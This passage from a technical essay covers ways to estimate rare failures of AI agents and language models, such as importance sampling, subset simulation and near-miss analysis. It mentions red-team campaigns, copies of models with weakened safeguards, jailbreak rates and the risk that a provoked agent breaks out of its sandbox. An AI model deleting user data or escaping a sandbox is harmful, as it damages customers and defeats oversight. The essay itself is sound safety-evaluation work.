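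A larger saving comes from testing where failures are common. Suppose again that all the old agent's deletions happen to users who give it full access to their machine, that these users send 1% of tasks, and that the agent deletes data in 1% of those. To detect a halving within this group, the company needs only 4,670 tasks per arm. It can then multiply each group's failure rate by the group's share of deployment and add up the results. (Importance sampling applies a similar correction to individual samples.)

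The company has to know these shares and also test tasks from the other users. If the training halves the deletion rate in the risky group but causes deletions in 1 of 10,000 tasks everywhere else, the overall rate rises from 1 to about 1.5 in 10,000. A test of 4,670 ordinary tasks would have a 63% chance of showing no deletions.

Skilled attackers can make each trial more informative. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign then shifts the odds towards safety by a factor of nine, about as much as 4,400 clean prompts would at a harm rate of 0.1%. If the campaign instead succeeds against 85% of safe models, even five failed campaigns together are weaker evidence than one in the first case. Testers therefore have to measure these success rates on models they already know to be safe or unsafe. They also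 have to count a campaign of a hundred connected prompts as one trial.

Bayesian priors can reduce the amount of testing by using earlier evidence. But if the company uses the same prior for both agents and neither fails in equally long tests, each agent still has a 50% chance of being the safer one. Suppose the company knows the old failure rate from long experience and assigns a 75% probability to training having halved it and 25% to no change. Completing 10,000 tasks without a failure raises the 75% to 83%. A sceptic who starts at 25% ends up at 35%, and still disagrees with the company mainly because they started with different priors.

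The company could also stop testing as soon as it has enough evidence, but only with a method designed for this. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who keeps checking an ordinary p-value will eventually get a significant result even if there is no difference. They use an *e-process*, which behaves like the money of a gambler who bets against the hypothesis of no difference. If that hypothesis is true, the gambler cannot expect to profit, and the chance of ever turning 1 dollar into 20 is at most 5%.

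For the two coding agents, the gambler could multiply the capital by 4/3 whenever the old agent fails and by 2/3 whenever the new one does. If the new agent never fails, the capital passes 20 after eleven failures of the old one, whereas a one-sided test of fixed length needs only five. If the training halves the failure rate, the company needs about 370,000 tasks per arm on average, roughly as many as for a fixed-length one-sided test with 80% power. The company can stop much earlier when the effect is large, but it can't know in advance how long the test will take.

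Bayesian methods do not automatically solve this problem. According to *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), Bayes factors (likelihood ratios averaged over a prior) are unaffected by stopping rules only under specific conditions. Reichherzer and colleagues chose the length of their 100,000-rollout test after looking at interim counts, so they caution that its 95% interval is only nominal.

If the company wants to replace an expensive monitor with a cheaper one, it may only need to show that the failure rate rises by no more than a chosen amount, called a *non-inferiority margin*. Suppose each monitor misses deletions in 1 of 10,000 tasks, and the company accepts an increase of at most 1 in 10,000. A one-sided test with 80% power then needs about 124,000 tasks per monitor. But over 100,000 tasks in deployment, this margin would allow ten more customers to lose their data. Halving the margin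 raises the requirement to about 495,000 tasks per monitor.

### When the choice of method changes the verdict

A developer may want to combine dozens of small test suites, most of which had no failures in either arm. Medical researchers combine clinical trials in a *meta-analysis*, and a dispute about the diabetes drug rosiglitazone showed how much the result can depend on the method. In 2007, Nissen and Wolski combined trials of the drug and found that it raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. The events were rare, and of the 48 trials that Gronsbell and colleagues reanalysed, 10 had no heart attacks in either arm and 25 had no cardiovascular deaths in either arm.

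Nissen and Wolski used the Peto method. For each trial, it compares the number of events in the treated group with the number expected if the drug made no difference. It works when one arm has no events, but a trial with none in either arm has no effect on the result. The Mantel–Haenszel method instead calculates a weighted average of the trials' odds ratios. To avoid dividing by zero, analysts often apply a *continuity correction*, adding half an event to each cell of a trial's table. For two equally large arms without events, the correction produces a ratio of exactly 1, so a trial with no information about the ratio becomes evidence that the drug has no effect. If one arm is twice as large as the other, the correction creates a twofold difference in risk even though neither arm had an event.

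Gronsbell and colleagues obtained the following p-values.

| Method | Heart attack | Cardiovascular death |
|---|---|---|
| Peto | 0.032 | 0.060 |
| Mantel–Haenszel, no correction | 0.033 | 0.057 |
| Mantel–Haenszel, half an event added | 0.163 | 0.541 |
| Exact method that lets the effect vary between trials | 0.047 | 0.010 |

Depending on the statistical method, the same drug trials show a significant increase in heart attacks alone, in both heart attacks and cardiovascular deaths, or in neither. In simulations where the drug had no effect on average but its effect varied between trials, the Peto and Mantel–Haenszel methods produced too many false alarms, and only the exact method consistently kept the false alarm rate below 5%. This is a good reason to prefer the exact method when test suites differ a lot from each other.

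The choice of trials also mattered. *Rosiglitazone* (Friedrich, Beyene and Adhikari, 2009) added 12 trials with no heart attacks or cardiovascular deaths and measured the difference between the two risks instead of their ratio. Neither increase was then significant (p = 0.06 for heart attacks and 0.16 for deaths). Both were significant (p = 0.01 and 0.03) when the analysis went back to the odds ratio and kept only the comparisons in which rosiglitazone was the only difference between the groups.

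Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Utilization of the evidence from studies with no events in meta-analyses*, examined 640 reviews of harmful side effects. Of the 223 reviews that had trials with no events in either arm, 76% left those trials out, and 87% of the reviews that omitted them did not discuss how this might affect the result. Xu and colleagues argue that whether such trials are informative depends on the method and its assumptions.

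If the coding agent deletes no databases in either arm of the test suites, the company can't tell whether the training halved the failure rate, but it can conclude that the training would probably save few databases per 100,000 tasks. The company should choose which of these two questions it wants to answer before it sees the results.

Healio's *Rosiglitazone increases CV risk especially HF events* (2020) reports a later analysis of rosiglitazone that included more events, with 274 cardiovascular events in the rosiglitazone group and 219 in the control group. The odds of an event were 33% higher with rosiglitazone. For heart attacks alone, the increase was 17% and no longer significant. These results were consistent under two continuity corrections and when the researchers included trials without events in either arm.

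## Can a failure be made common in testing and its true rate recovered by reweighting?

When the company knew that one small group of users caused all the deletions, it could test mostly that group's tasks and scale the result by the group's share of deployment. *Importance sampling* applies the same correction to single rollouts. The tester samples from a distribution in which failures are common, then gives each failure a smaller weight to offset how much more often it occurs there than in deployment.

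Take a single task on which the old coding agent deletes data once in 10,000 runs. The company first chooses a *proposal distribution*, which is usually an altered, more reckless copy of the agent. It draws N rollouts from the copy, and a grader marks each one as a failure or not. For every failure y, the company then calculates the *importance weight*

w(y) = p(y)/q(y),

where p(y) is the probability that the original agent would produce exactly this rollout and q(y) is the probability that the copy would. A language model assigns a probability to every piece of text it generates, so both versions can score the same transcript. Finally, the company adds up the weights of the failures and divides by N.

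If the copy deletes data in half its rollouts and is 5,000 times as likely as the original to produce each deletion, every deletion has a weight of 0.0002. In 500 rollouts the company sees about 250 deletions, with a total weight of about 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 0.0001, the original agent's rate.

To see why this works in general, let μ be the failure rate, and let f(y) be 1 if y is a failure and 0 if it is not. The average result for one rollout from the copy is

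Σ q(y) × [p(y)/q(y)] × f(y) = Σ p(y) × f(y) = μ.

Because q cancels, the estimate is *unbiased*, meaning its average over many repetitions of the test equals the true rate. This requires only that q(y) be above zero for every failure the original agent can produce, because the sum leaves out any failure the copy can never produce.

The choice of proposal determines how far a single estimate is likely to be from that average. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show that the variance of the estimate, divided by μ², is

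(1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the proportion of the copy's rollouts that fail, and χ² measures how unequal the weights of the failures are. The ideal proposal is q*(y) = p(y)f(y)/μ, which produces only failures and keeps their relative frequencies. Every weight then equals μ, so one rollout would give the exact answer, but building this proposal requires already knowing μ.

In the example, r is one half and the weights are equal, so the bracket equals 1 and the relative standard error is 1/√500, or about 4.5%. Direct sampling uses the original agent as the proposal, so r is 0.0001, the bracket is about 10,000, and the same precision requires about 5 million rollouts.

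### A proposal that misses one kind of failure

Now suppose the agent deletes data in two ways. In 2 of 100,000 runs it empties the wrong folder, and in 8 of 100,000 it runs an outdated script. The altered copy empties the wrong folder in half of its runs but uses the script in only 1 of 100,000. It can still produce both kinds of failure, so the estimate is still unbiased.

In a test of 500 rollouts, however, there is a 99.5% chance that the script never runs. The company then estimates a rate of about 2 in 100,000, with a 95% interval from 1.8 to 2.2, when the true rate is 10 in 100,000. In the remaining 0.5% of tests, a script deletion appears with a weight of 8 and raises the estimate to 1.6%, about 160 times the true rate. These errors balance out over thousands of tests, but they don't in the single test that a company runs.

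A common safeguard is to draw some samples from the original distribution. If a tenth come from there, no weight can exceed 10, which prevents extreme overestimates. But this hardly helps to find the missing failures, because only 50 of the 500 rollouts would come from the original agent, and the chance that at least one of them runs the script is 0.4%.

Yang and colleagues search for a proposal by training a copy of the model to increase some measurable signal, such as the probability of a delete command. They argue that it is better for this signal to be too broad than too narrow. If it also rewards delete commands that fail for lack of permission, the company wastes some samples on harmless rollouts. But if it ignores one way of deleting data, the copy may rarely use that method, and a penalty that keeps the copy close to the original will not correct this.

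Reweighting also changes the effect of grading errors. In the first example, each harmless rollout has a weight of about 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of a real deletion. If the grader wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless rollouts, there is a 22% chance of at least one false alarm among the roughly 250 in the sample. A single false alarm raises the estimate from 0.01% to 0.41%. People can check for false alarms by reading the flagged transcripts, since there are only about 250.

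### Effective sample size

Testers usually check the weights with the *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw². It equals the number of samples when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 when a single weight dominates. *Efficiency versus Robustness under Tail Misspecification* (2026), which estimates the risk of large financial losses, also records the largest weight's share of the total. A small effective sample size or a large share means that a few samples may determine the result.

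Neither check can detect a failure that never appeared in the sample. In the test that missed the script, the 250 deletions all have about the same weight, so their effective sample size is close to 250, the best possible value. *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect* (2026) shows the same problem using a distribution of eight separate clusters, where proposals had high effective sample sizes because they closely fitted the clusters they covered. A proposal that matched one cluster exactly had an effective sample size of 98% or more of the actual sample, although it missed 87% of the probability. Some trained proposals that covered two clusters had values between 91% and 97% and still missed at least 78% of the probability.

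The effective sample size can also be low when the estimate is good, if the calculation includes harmless rollouts. Suppose a copy fails in 998 of 1,000 rollouts, and the two harmless ones have weights of about 500 each. The effective sample size is then about 2, but the estimate of the failure rate is very accurate because harmless rollouts add nothing to it. *Importance Sampling and its Optimality for Stochastic Simulation Models* (2017) therefore recommends calculating the effective sample size from only the samples in which the event occurs. In its simulations, estimates tended to be far off when this version was close to 1, while a low value of the general version did not necessarily indicate a poor estimate.

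Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, propose another diagnostic but give an example that defeats it too. In the example, all but one of a very large number of samples have a weight of one half, and the remaining one accounts for the other half of the total. The results look stable until the test is long enough to include that one.

### Tests with known failure rates

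Testing the method's accuracy requires rare events whose true rates are known. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, measured such rates by brute force in three small transformers (the type of neural network behind language models). They ran each model on 2³², or about 4.3 billion, random text inputs from each of eight distributions and counted how often each *token*, a word or fragment of a word, was the model's top prediction. They then selected tokens with rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method was allowed 2¹⁶, or 65,536, model runs, so direct sampling would usually have missed the chosen token. Even the reference values are rough at the lower end, since a rate of 10⁻⁹ means only about four occurrences in 4.3 billion inputs.

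Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with *activation extrapolation*, which estimates the failure rate without searching for failures. It records a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers) on ordinary inputs, fits a probability distribution to them, and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region that would produce the failure. Their best version splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 samples into 4.3 billion synthetic ones.

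Both importance-sampling methods were more accurate than this on average. A simpler extrapolation, which fits a bell curve to the gap between the token's score and the highest score, was barely better than guessing the same rate for every token.

Importance sampling has to find failures, though, which can be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose output looks random. The probability of a chosen output is easy to estimate by treating the output as random, even though nobody can find an input that produces it.

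The Alignment Research Center hopes to do something similar for catastrophic behaviour. If a system behaves catastrophically only when 20 internal features are active together, and each is active 1% of the time, multiplying those rates gives an estimated probability of 10⁻⁴⁰. That estimate would be far too low if the features shared a hidden cause. The center acknowledged that its approach had not yet beaten importance sampling in experiments.

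### Harmful answers, rare words and arithmetic errors

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to estimate how often five open models give harmful answers, drawing the samples from copies of each model with weakened safeguards. The estimates generally agreed with those from direct sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough for probabilities of about 10⁻⁴. Weakening the safeguards further produced more harmful answers but also made the copy less like the original, so the copy with the weakest safeguards did not give the best estimates. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and invented facts, and saved the most samples where the behaviour was rarest.

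The comparison is weakest for the rarest answers. Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request. At a true rate of 10⁻⁴, that many samples contain one harmful answer on average. They also excluded requests whose direct samples contained no harmful answers. A request with a true rate of 10⁻⁵ stayed in only if a harmful answer appeared by chance, and its reference rate was then at least ten times too high. Much smaller estimates, such as the 1 in 8 million for the request about xenophobic attitudes, had no direct count to confirm them.

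Yang and colleagues solved this problem by choosing simpler events. Most of their 319 events were the appearance of a particular token in a short continuation of a prompt such as "Once upon a time". They sampled ordinary rollouts and added up the model's probability of producing the token at each step until it appeared. This gave a precise reference rate even if the token never appeared. For the rarest event, with a rate of about 10⁻⁹, a million rollouts gave a relative error of 1.3%, whereas counting occurrences would have taken about 10¹¹ rollouts for an error of 10%.

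They judged each method by how many samples it needed for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true rate. For tokens with rates between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ in 50-token continuations by GPT-2 Small, importance sampling needed about 1,100 samples and direct sampling about 92 million. Even counting the time spent training the proposal, importance sampling reduced computing time for events in this range by an average factor of more than 800.

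The compute needed for training matters more when the event is less rare. In the results below, the event was three words appearing in a set order within ten tokens.

| True rate | Direct samples | Importance samples | Total computing cost of direct sampling relative to importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 in 1,000 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 |
| 1.0 in 10,000 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42 |
| 3.0 in 100,000 | 99,215 | 256 | 1.4 |
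| 5.8 in 1 million | 521,040 | 512 | 7.6 |
| 1.3 in 1 million | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35 |

Direct sampling was more efficient at 1 in 10,000, the invented coding agent's failure rate. When the three words could appear in any order, the largest efficiency gain was only 11-fold, because the proposal had to cover more ways of producing them. Real failures such as data loss can probably happen in many more ways.

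An error of a factor of ten is also too large for many safety trials. Two estimates with errors that large could show that an intervention made failures a thousand times rarer, but not that it halved their rate. The advantage over direct sampling shrank as Yang and colleagues required more accuracy, and even their strictest standard allowed an error of about a factor of three.

In those experiments the input stayed fixed and the output varied. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) instead looked for the inputs on which a model fails. They made roughly 100,000 variants of each of several school mathematics problems by changing names and numbers, and took the majority vote of several answers to each variant. The remaining errors were concentrated in a few variants. On one problem, 82% of the errors by gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, came from variants with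 the fraction 2/7.

Kim and colleagues identified which values caused errors and tested them more often, which reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of up to 156. The largest reduction came when Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite kept getting the same multiplication wrong. For every other combination of model and problem, the reduction was at most 17-fold, and for a few there was almost none because the errors were spread out. On one problem, the method estimated two models' error rates at 0.025% and 0.061%, a difference that would not show in an ordinary benchmark score.

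Kim and colleagues had tested every variant, so they knew the true rate and could check their error bars against it. They repeated each estimate 100 times and reported only the settings in which about 99% of the 99% confidence intervals contained the true rate. A developer who does not know the true rate cannot filter results this way.

### Why long agent sessions are difficult

The weight of a rollout is the product of p/q over all the tokens the model generates. If the altered copy is 1% less likely than the original to choose each token of a particular failure, the weight is about 1.7 after 50 tokens and about 23,000 after 1,000. Small per-token differences can therefore leave a failure badly under-represented by the end of a long session.

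Chatterjee and Diaconis show that, under certain conditions, reweighting needs roughly e^L samples. For a failure rate, L is the average logarithm of the weight over the failures that the original model would produce, with the weights scaled to average 1. If L grows by 0.01 per token, doubling the length of a session squares the number of samples needed, from about 22,000 at 1,000 tokens to about 485 million at 2,000 tokens.

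Yang and colleagues tested continuations of at most 50 tokens, and Angell and colleagues tested single answers from models that do not write out their reasoning first. A coding agent may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning and commands before it deletes anything. The weight includes a factor for each of these tokens, but none for the text the agent reads. Angell and colleagues point out that a simulated user's replies cancel out because their probability depends only on the conversation so far. The same holds for the outputs of simulated tools.

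Some of Angell and colleagues' proposals limit the product by having the altered copy write only the opening of an answer and the original model finish it, so every later token contributes a factor of 1. This works if the failure depends on an early decision, but not if the agent works normally for an hour and then picks the wrong folder. *Multilevel splitting* needs no altered copy, because it repeatedly restarts the original agent from its most dangerous partial runs.

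### Checking each arm separately

If the company had good proposals for both of its coding agents, it could compare their failure rates with far fewer rollouts. With 500 rollouts per arm and a relative error of 4.5% in each, it could measure the ratio of the two rates with a standard error of about 6%. The direct comparison needed about half a million rollouts per arm to detect a halving of the failure rate.

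But a proposal that misses some failures can distort the comparison between arms more than it distorts either estimate. Suppose the agent empties the wrong folder in 2 of 100,000 runs and runs the outdated script in 8. Safety training would probably focus on the failure testers had seen, the wrong-folder deletions. If training cuts those to 0.2 in 100,000 and doesn't affect the script failures, the true rate falls by 18%, from 10 to 8.2. If the proposal misses the script failures in both arms, the estimated rate falls by 90%, from 2 to 0.2. The errors cancel only if the proposals miss the same proportion of failures in each arm, and an intervention that stops only some kinds of failure changes that proportion.

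The company could use one set of rollouts for both arms, since only p(y) in the weight changes. This saves computing time but makes the problem worse if training has moved the remaining failures to regions that the shared proposal rarely samples.

It is easier to show that a proposal misses some kinds of failure than to show that it covers them all. The company can collect transcripts of deletions from incident reports, red-team exercises and ordinary tests, then compute how probable each transcript is under each arm's agent and under that arm's proposal. If a transcript is less probable under the proposal than under the agent, the proposal under-represents that kind of failure. Several proposals built in different ways should also give similar estimates, although they could all miss the same kind of failure.

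Ordinary rollouts give a loose upper bound on the rate of deletions the proposal missed, and this bound doesn't depend on the proposal. If 30,000 rollouts contain no such deletion, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the combined rate of all of them. That is as high as the old agent's entire failure rate, and tightening the bound would require the large number of ordinary rollouts that importance sampling was supposed to avoid.

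### Is it safe to provoke severe failures?

To estimate how often an agent destroys data, the company would build a version that does so half the time and run it hundreds of times. If that version reached a live system, it could do more damage in an afternoon than the original agent would in years. Someone who stole it could also misuse it, since it would be a capable model with weakened safeguards.

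The usual reply is to run the altered copy in a sandbox with dummy data, simulated tools and no outside connections. This is a good answer for deletions and unauthorised payments, because a simulated command does no harm. The company can also restrict access to the copy during the test and delete it afterwards. Methods that alter a model's internals need its weights anyway, so the developer, or someone it trusts with them, has to run the test.

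A sandbox offers less protection when the output itself is harmful, since working instructions for a weapon are as dangerous in a test log as in a chat window. It also offers less protection against an agent skilled enough to break out, because the test deliberately makes that agent more likely to try.

Reweighting corrects for the difference between the altered copy and the original agent, but not for any difference between the original agent's behaviour in a sandbox and in a customer's system.

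Activation extrapolation needs only ordinary rollouts, so developers can use it for failures that they should not provoke even in isolation. Its accuracy scores do not reflect this advantage.

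## Can a catastrophe's probability be built up from less severe events?

A coding agent that permanently destroys a customer's data may first do something less serious, such as opening a live system it had no reason to touch. These milder events are more common, so a developer can measure how often they occur and how often each leads to something worse. *Multilevel splitting* and the closely related *subset simulation* multiply these proportions to estimate the probability of the catastrophe. Both sample from the original agent, so they don't need the altered copy or weights used in importance sampling.

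Suppose the company sorts rollouts into five levels of severity. At level 1 the agent runs a command outside the folder it was given. At level 2 it does so on a live system, at level 3 the command is a deletion, at level 4 the deletion succeeds, and at level 5 no backup survives. Every rollout that reaches one level has also passed all the lower ones. If F₁ to F₅ are the events of reaching each level, then

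P(F₅) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × P(F₃ | F₂) × P(F₄ | F₃) × P(F₅ | F₄),

where P(F₂ | F₁) is the probability of reaching level 2 given that the rollout has reached level 1. If each of the five factors is one tenth, the probability of permanent loss is 10⁻⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

This equation is exact even when the stages are dependent, because each factor is conditional on the earlier stages. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, illustrates it with a coin. Ten heads in a row is rare, but each head has a probability of one half given the earlier ones, and multiplying the ten halves gives a probability of 1 in 1,024.

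### How the algorithm works

Subset simulation chooses the levels automatically if every sample has a numerical severity score. With 1,000 samples per stage, it works as follows.

1. Draw 1,000 samples from the original distribution and score them.
2. Keep the 100 most severe. The score that separates them from the rest becomes the first threshold, which about a tenth of ordinary samples exceed.
3. Starting from each of these 100 "seeds", generate nine more samples by making one small random change after another. If a change takes the score below the threshold, reject it and count the previous sample again. A further acceptance rule keeps the samples in the proportions in which the original distribution would produce them above the threshold.
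4. Find the most severe tenth of the new set, and repeat until at least a tenth of a set are real failures.

For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁵, the first four sets each contribute a threshold and a factor of one tenth. In the fifth set, about 100 of the 1,000 samples are failures, which contributes the last factor of about one tenth. The procedure takes 1,000 + 4 × 900 = 4,600 samples. The same number of ordinary rollouts would have a 4.5% chance of containing at least one failure. In Zuev's test on a simple mathematical problem with a true probability of 10⁻¹⁰, 9,100 samples gave an estimate of 1.58 × 10⁻¹⁰.

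Each stage adds some error. If all samples were independent, each factor in the example would have a relative standard error of about 9.5%, and their product one of about 21%. But new samples resemble the seeds they came from. Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2022), in *Branching Subset Simulation*, give the relative error of a stage with probability P and n samples as

√[(1 − P)/(nP) × (1 + γ)],

where γ measures how strongly the samples are correlated. If γ is 3 in the four later stages, the total error rises to 39%, which is too large to detect a halving of the failure rate. The company would need roughly 25,000 rollouts per arm for that, compared with about 4.7 million under direct sampling.

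The small random changes are easy to make when a sample is a list of numbers, as in most engineering problems, but harder when it is text. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) make them by cutting a generated story at a random point and having the model rewrite the rest. Multilevel splitting does something similar for a process that unfolds over time. When a run of the coding agent reaches a new level, the company saves the transcript and the simulated environment, then continues the run from there several times with fresh randomness.

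### Runaway answers in twelve models

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applied subset simulation to prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, draws 200 random numbers and converts them into a 40-token prompt, using a language model's representation of its vocabulary as points in space. Changing the numbers slightly produces a related prompt. The method requires only the tested model's answers, so it also works on commercial models whose internals are secret.

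They measured two failures that waste computing power: answers of at least 20,000 tokens, and answers that consist almost entirely of repetition. They tested ten open-weight models for both failures but tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only for long answers. Some of the results for long answers follow.

| Model tested | Vocabulary used to build the prompts | Rate of answers with at least 20,000 tokens | Prompts tested |
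|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | Qwen3-0.6B | 100% | 200 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | Its own | 54.5% | 200 |
| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.93% | 2,800 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-0.6B | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | Qwen3-0.6B | 0.034% | 3,700 |

The tests with only 200 prompts did not use splitting. If at least 20 of the first 200 prompts caused the failure, Eshra and colleagues reported that proportion. The tests that used splitting took between 1,900 and 3,700 prompts.

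All these rates are for artificial strings of tokens, which differ greatly from what users type. For Nemotron Nano, changing the vocabulary used to build the prompts changed the rate by a factor of almost 60. Eshra and colleagues therefore caution against reading the rates as failure rates in deployment. They offer them as a way to compare models on the same prompts, though the comparison holds only for those prompts.

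To check the method's accuracy, they repeated it five times in each of four settings and compared each setting's average with the estimate from direct sampling. All four averages fell within the 95% confidence intervals from direct sampling. They make no claim about accuracy at much lower rates, where they had no direct count for comparison.

Ties are one possible source of error, since two answers can have exactly the same length. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that their program does not correct for ties. In one mathematical example from *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015), a version of splitting that mishandled ties gave an estimate almost 100 times too low.

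### Learning how close a sample is to failure

Length is a convenient severity score because a 20,000-token answer must reach 2,000 tokens first. Most harmful behaviour has no such scale. For example, a model either explains how to make a weapon or refuses, and two refusals may look the same even if the model was much closer to complying in one case.

*SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) learns the score from examples. It records how a neural network represents known failures and known harmless cases, then scores new samples by how close they are to the failures. The method was first tested on images of handwritten digits, where a failure was a misreading after random disturbances to the image. Across 100 images, the true failure rate averaged 0.40%. The learned scores gave almost exactly that figure, while a conventional version of subset simulation gave 0.96%.

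Wang and colleagues then estimated how often users would *jailbreak* Llama-3.1-8B, that is, get it to answer a harmful request despite its safeguards. They took the score from the internal activations of a second model that judges whether answers are safe. The attacks succeeded 5% to 25% of the time, depending on the attack turn. To get a rate for all users, they multiplied this success rate by an assumed share of attackers. If 1 user in 1,000 is an attacker, the overall rate is between 5 and 25 per 100,000. This rate is low mainly because of the assumed share of attackers, which no deployment data support.

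The estimates differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average, but the reference rates were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the estimates could be further than 2.6% from the true rates.

The learned score also needs a correction, because it flags some harmless answers and misses some jailbreaks. Suppose it flags 0.02% of queries, 80% of those are real jailbreaks, and it misses half of all jailbreaks. The true rate is then 0.02% × 0.8/0.5 = 0.032%. When Wang and colleagues switched to another style of attack but kept the old correction, the error rose to about 42%. When they fitted a new correction to labelled examples of the new attack, the error fell to 2.9%. An intervention such as safety training could cause the same problem. If it mostly stops the jailbreaks that the score flags, the old correction will make the trained model look safer than it is.

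If the method's assumptions hold, there is provably at most a 5% chance that its estimate is more than 20 times too high. The method has no such guarantee against estimates that are far too low, which are the more dangerous mistake when the failure is catastrophic.

### When the best estimator depends on the cost of errors

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, July 2026) applied splitting to a model's activations. It used Wu and Hilton's benchmark, in which the inputs are strings of independently drawn tokens and the rare event is a small transformer ranking a particular token first. The severity score is that token's score minus the highest score of any other token, so it rises smoothly as the model gets closer to the event.

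Wu and Hilton found importance sampling more accurate than activation extrapolation. But they first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a developer would not know. When Parulekar and Liu left out this adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no input that produced them.

The ranking of the two activation methods depended on how heavily each kind of error was penalized. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting was more accurate in the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate as extrapolation in the two-layer model. Extrapolation tended to overestimate, and it did better when the penalty for a tenfold underestimate was almost five times the penalty for a tenfold overestimate.

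An estimator that errs high may suit a developer who wants a cautious figure for one model, but it can distort a comparison between two. The extrapolation method overestimated most for the rarest events. If it gave twice the true rate at 10⁻⁶ and ten times the true rate at 10⁻⁸, an intervention that cut a failure's rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸ would appear to make it only 20 times rarer instead of 100.

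Splitting in activation space samples from a distribution fitted to the activations, so it may count activations that no actual text could produce. Parulekar and Liu tested their method only on models with one to four layers, and it has not been tried on large models or realistic prompts.

### Near misses in reactors, traffic and factories

Outside a simulation, nobody can restart an accident from halfway through, so safety engineers have to work with the near misses that occur and estimate how many would have ended in disaster.

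Sometimes an accident clearly follows the same path as an earlier near miss. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling because they misread the situation. The reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time. Eighteen months later, a similar sequence of events melted part of the core at Three Mile Island.

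The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has analysed such incidents systematically since 1979. For each one, its analysts take the failures that occurred as given and use a model of the plant to calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed. They call the incident a *precursor* if the resulting probability of core damage is at least one in a million. Adding up these probabilities and dividing by the years of operation gives an estimated accident rate.

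*Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) applied this method to US reactors from 1969 to 1979. It found 169 precursors and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 severe accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. US commercial reactors have since operated for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core-damage accident, although even the lower estimate would predict about seven. The estimate may have been too high, or the changes after Three Mile Island may have made reactors much safer, and the later record is not enough to tell which.

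Road engineers can test their predictions more directly because crashes are common enough to count. They record *traffic conflicts*, in which two vehicles narrowly avoid a collision, and measure the time between one vehicle leaving a spot and the other reaching it. A gap of zero is a crash. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006), in *The extreme value theory approach to safety estimation*, used the distribution of these gaps at signalised intersections to predict right-angle crashes, without using crash records to fit the model. At 7 of 12 intersections, the prediction fell within the confidence interval for the historical crash rate. The predictions were imprecise because the observation periods were short. Simulations suggested that three to six weeks of observation would give about the same precision as four years of crash records.

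The longest-running dispute about near misses is in workplace safety. In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), the insurance engineer Herbert Heinrich reported that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents without injury. Many companies concluded that they could prevent deaths by reducing minor accidents. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), Manuele objected that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's original records are missing. He also pointed to US insurance data from 1999 to 2003, when claims below $2,000 became 34% less frequent but claims above $50,000 became only 7% less frequent.

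Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, found some support for Heinrich. They followed more than 25,000 US mining establishments over 13 years and found that those with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death later. Whether the numbers formed a triangle depended on the definition of severity. This supports using minor incidents to identify dangerous sites, but a measure that prevents minor incidents may not prevent deaths, because poor management could cause both.

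The 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery, which killed 15 people, showed that minor injury rates can be a misleading guide to the risk of catastrophe. An independent panel led by James Baker concluded in 2007 that BP had mistaken declining personal injury rates for evidence that its industrial processes were safe. Measures that prevent falls and cut hands do little to stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid.

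### When severe failures take a different path

All these methods rely on mild events leading towards the severe ones. The equation at the start of the section is true even when they don't, but a finite sample may then contain no mild events of the kind that leads to catastrophe.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO demonstrate this with a mathematical problem that has two routes to failure. Near ordinary inputs, severity rises faster along the first route, so the algorithm keeps seeds from that route. Further out, the second route becomes steeper and accounts for about 99% of failures. The true failure rate is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. In 100 runs with 500 samples per stage, 77 missed the second route and greatly underestimated the rate. The other 23 overestimated it, by a factor of about three on average. The average estimate over all 100 runs was 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, which is reasonably close to the true rate, but hardly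 any individual run produced an estimate that close.

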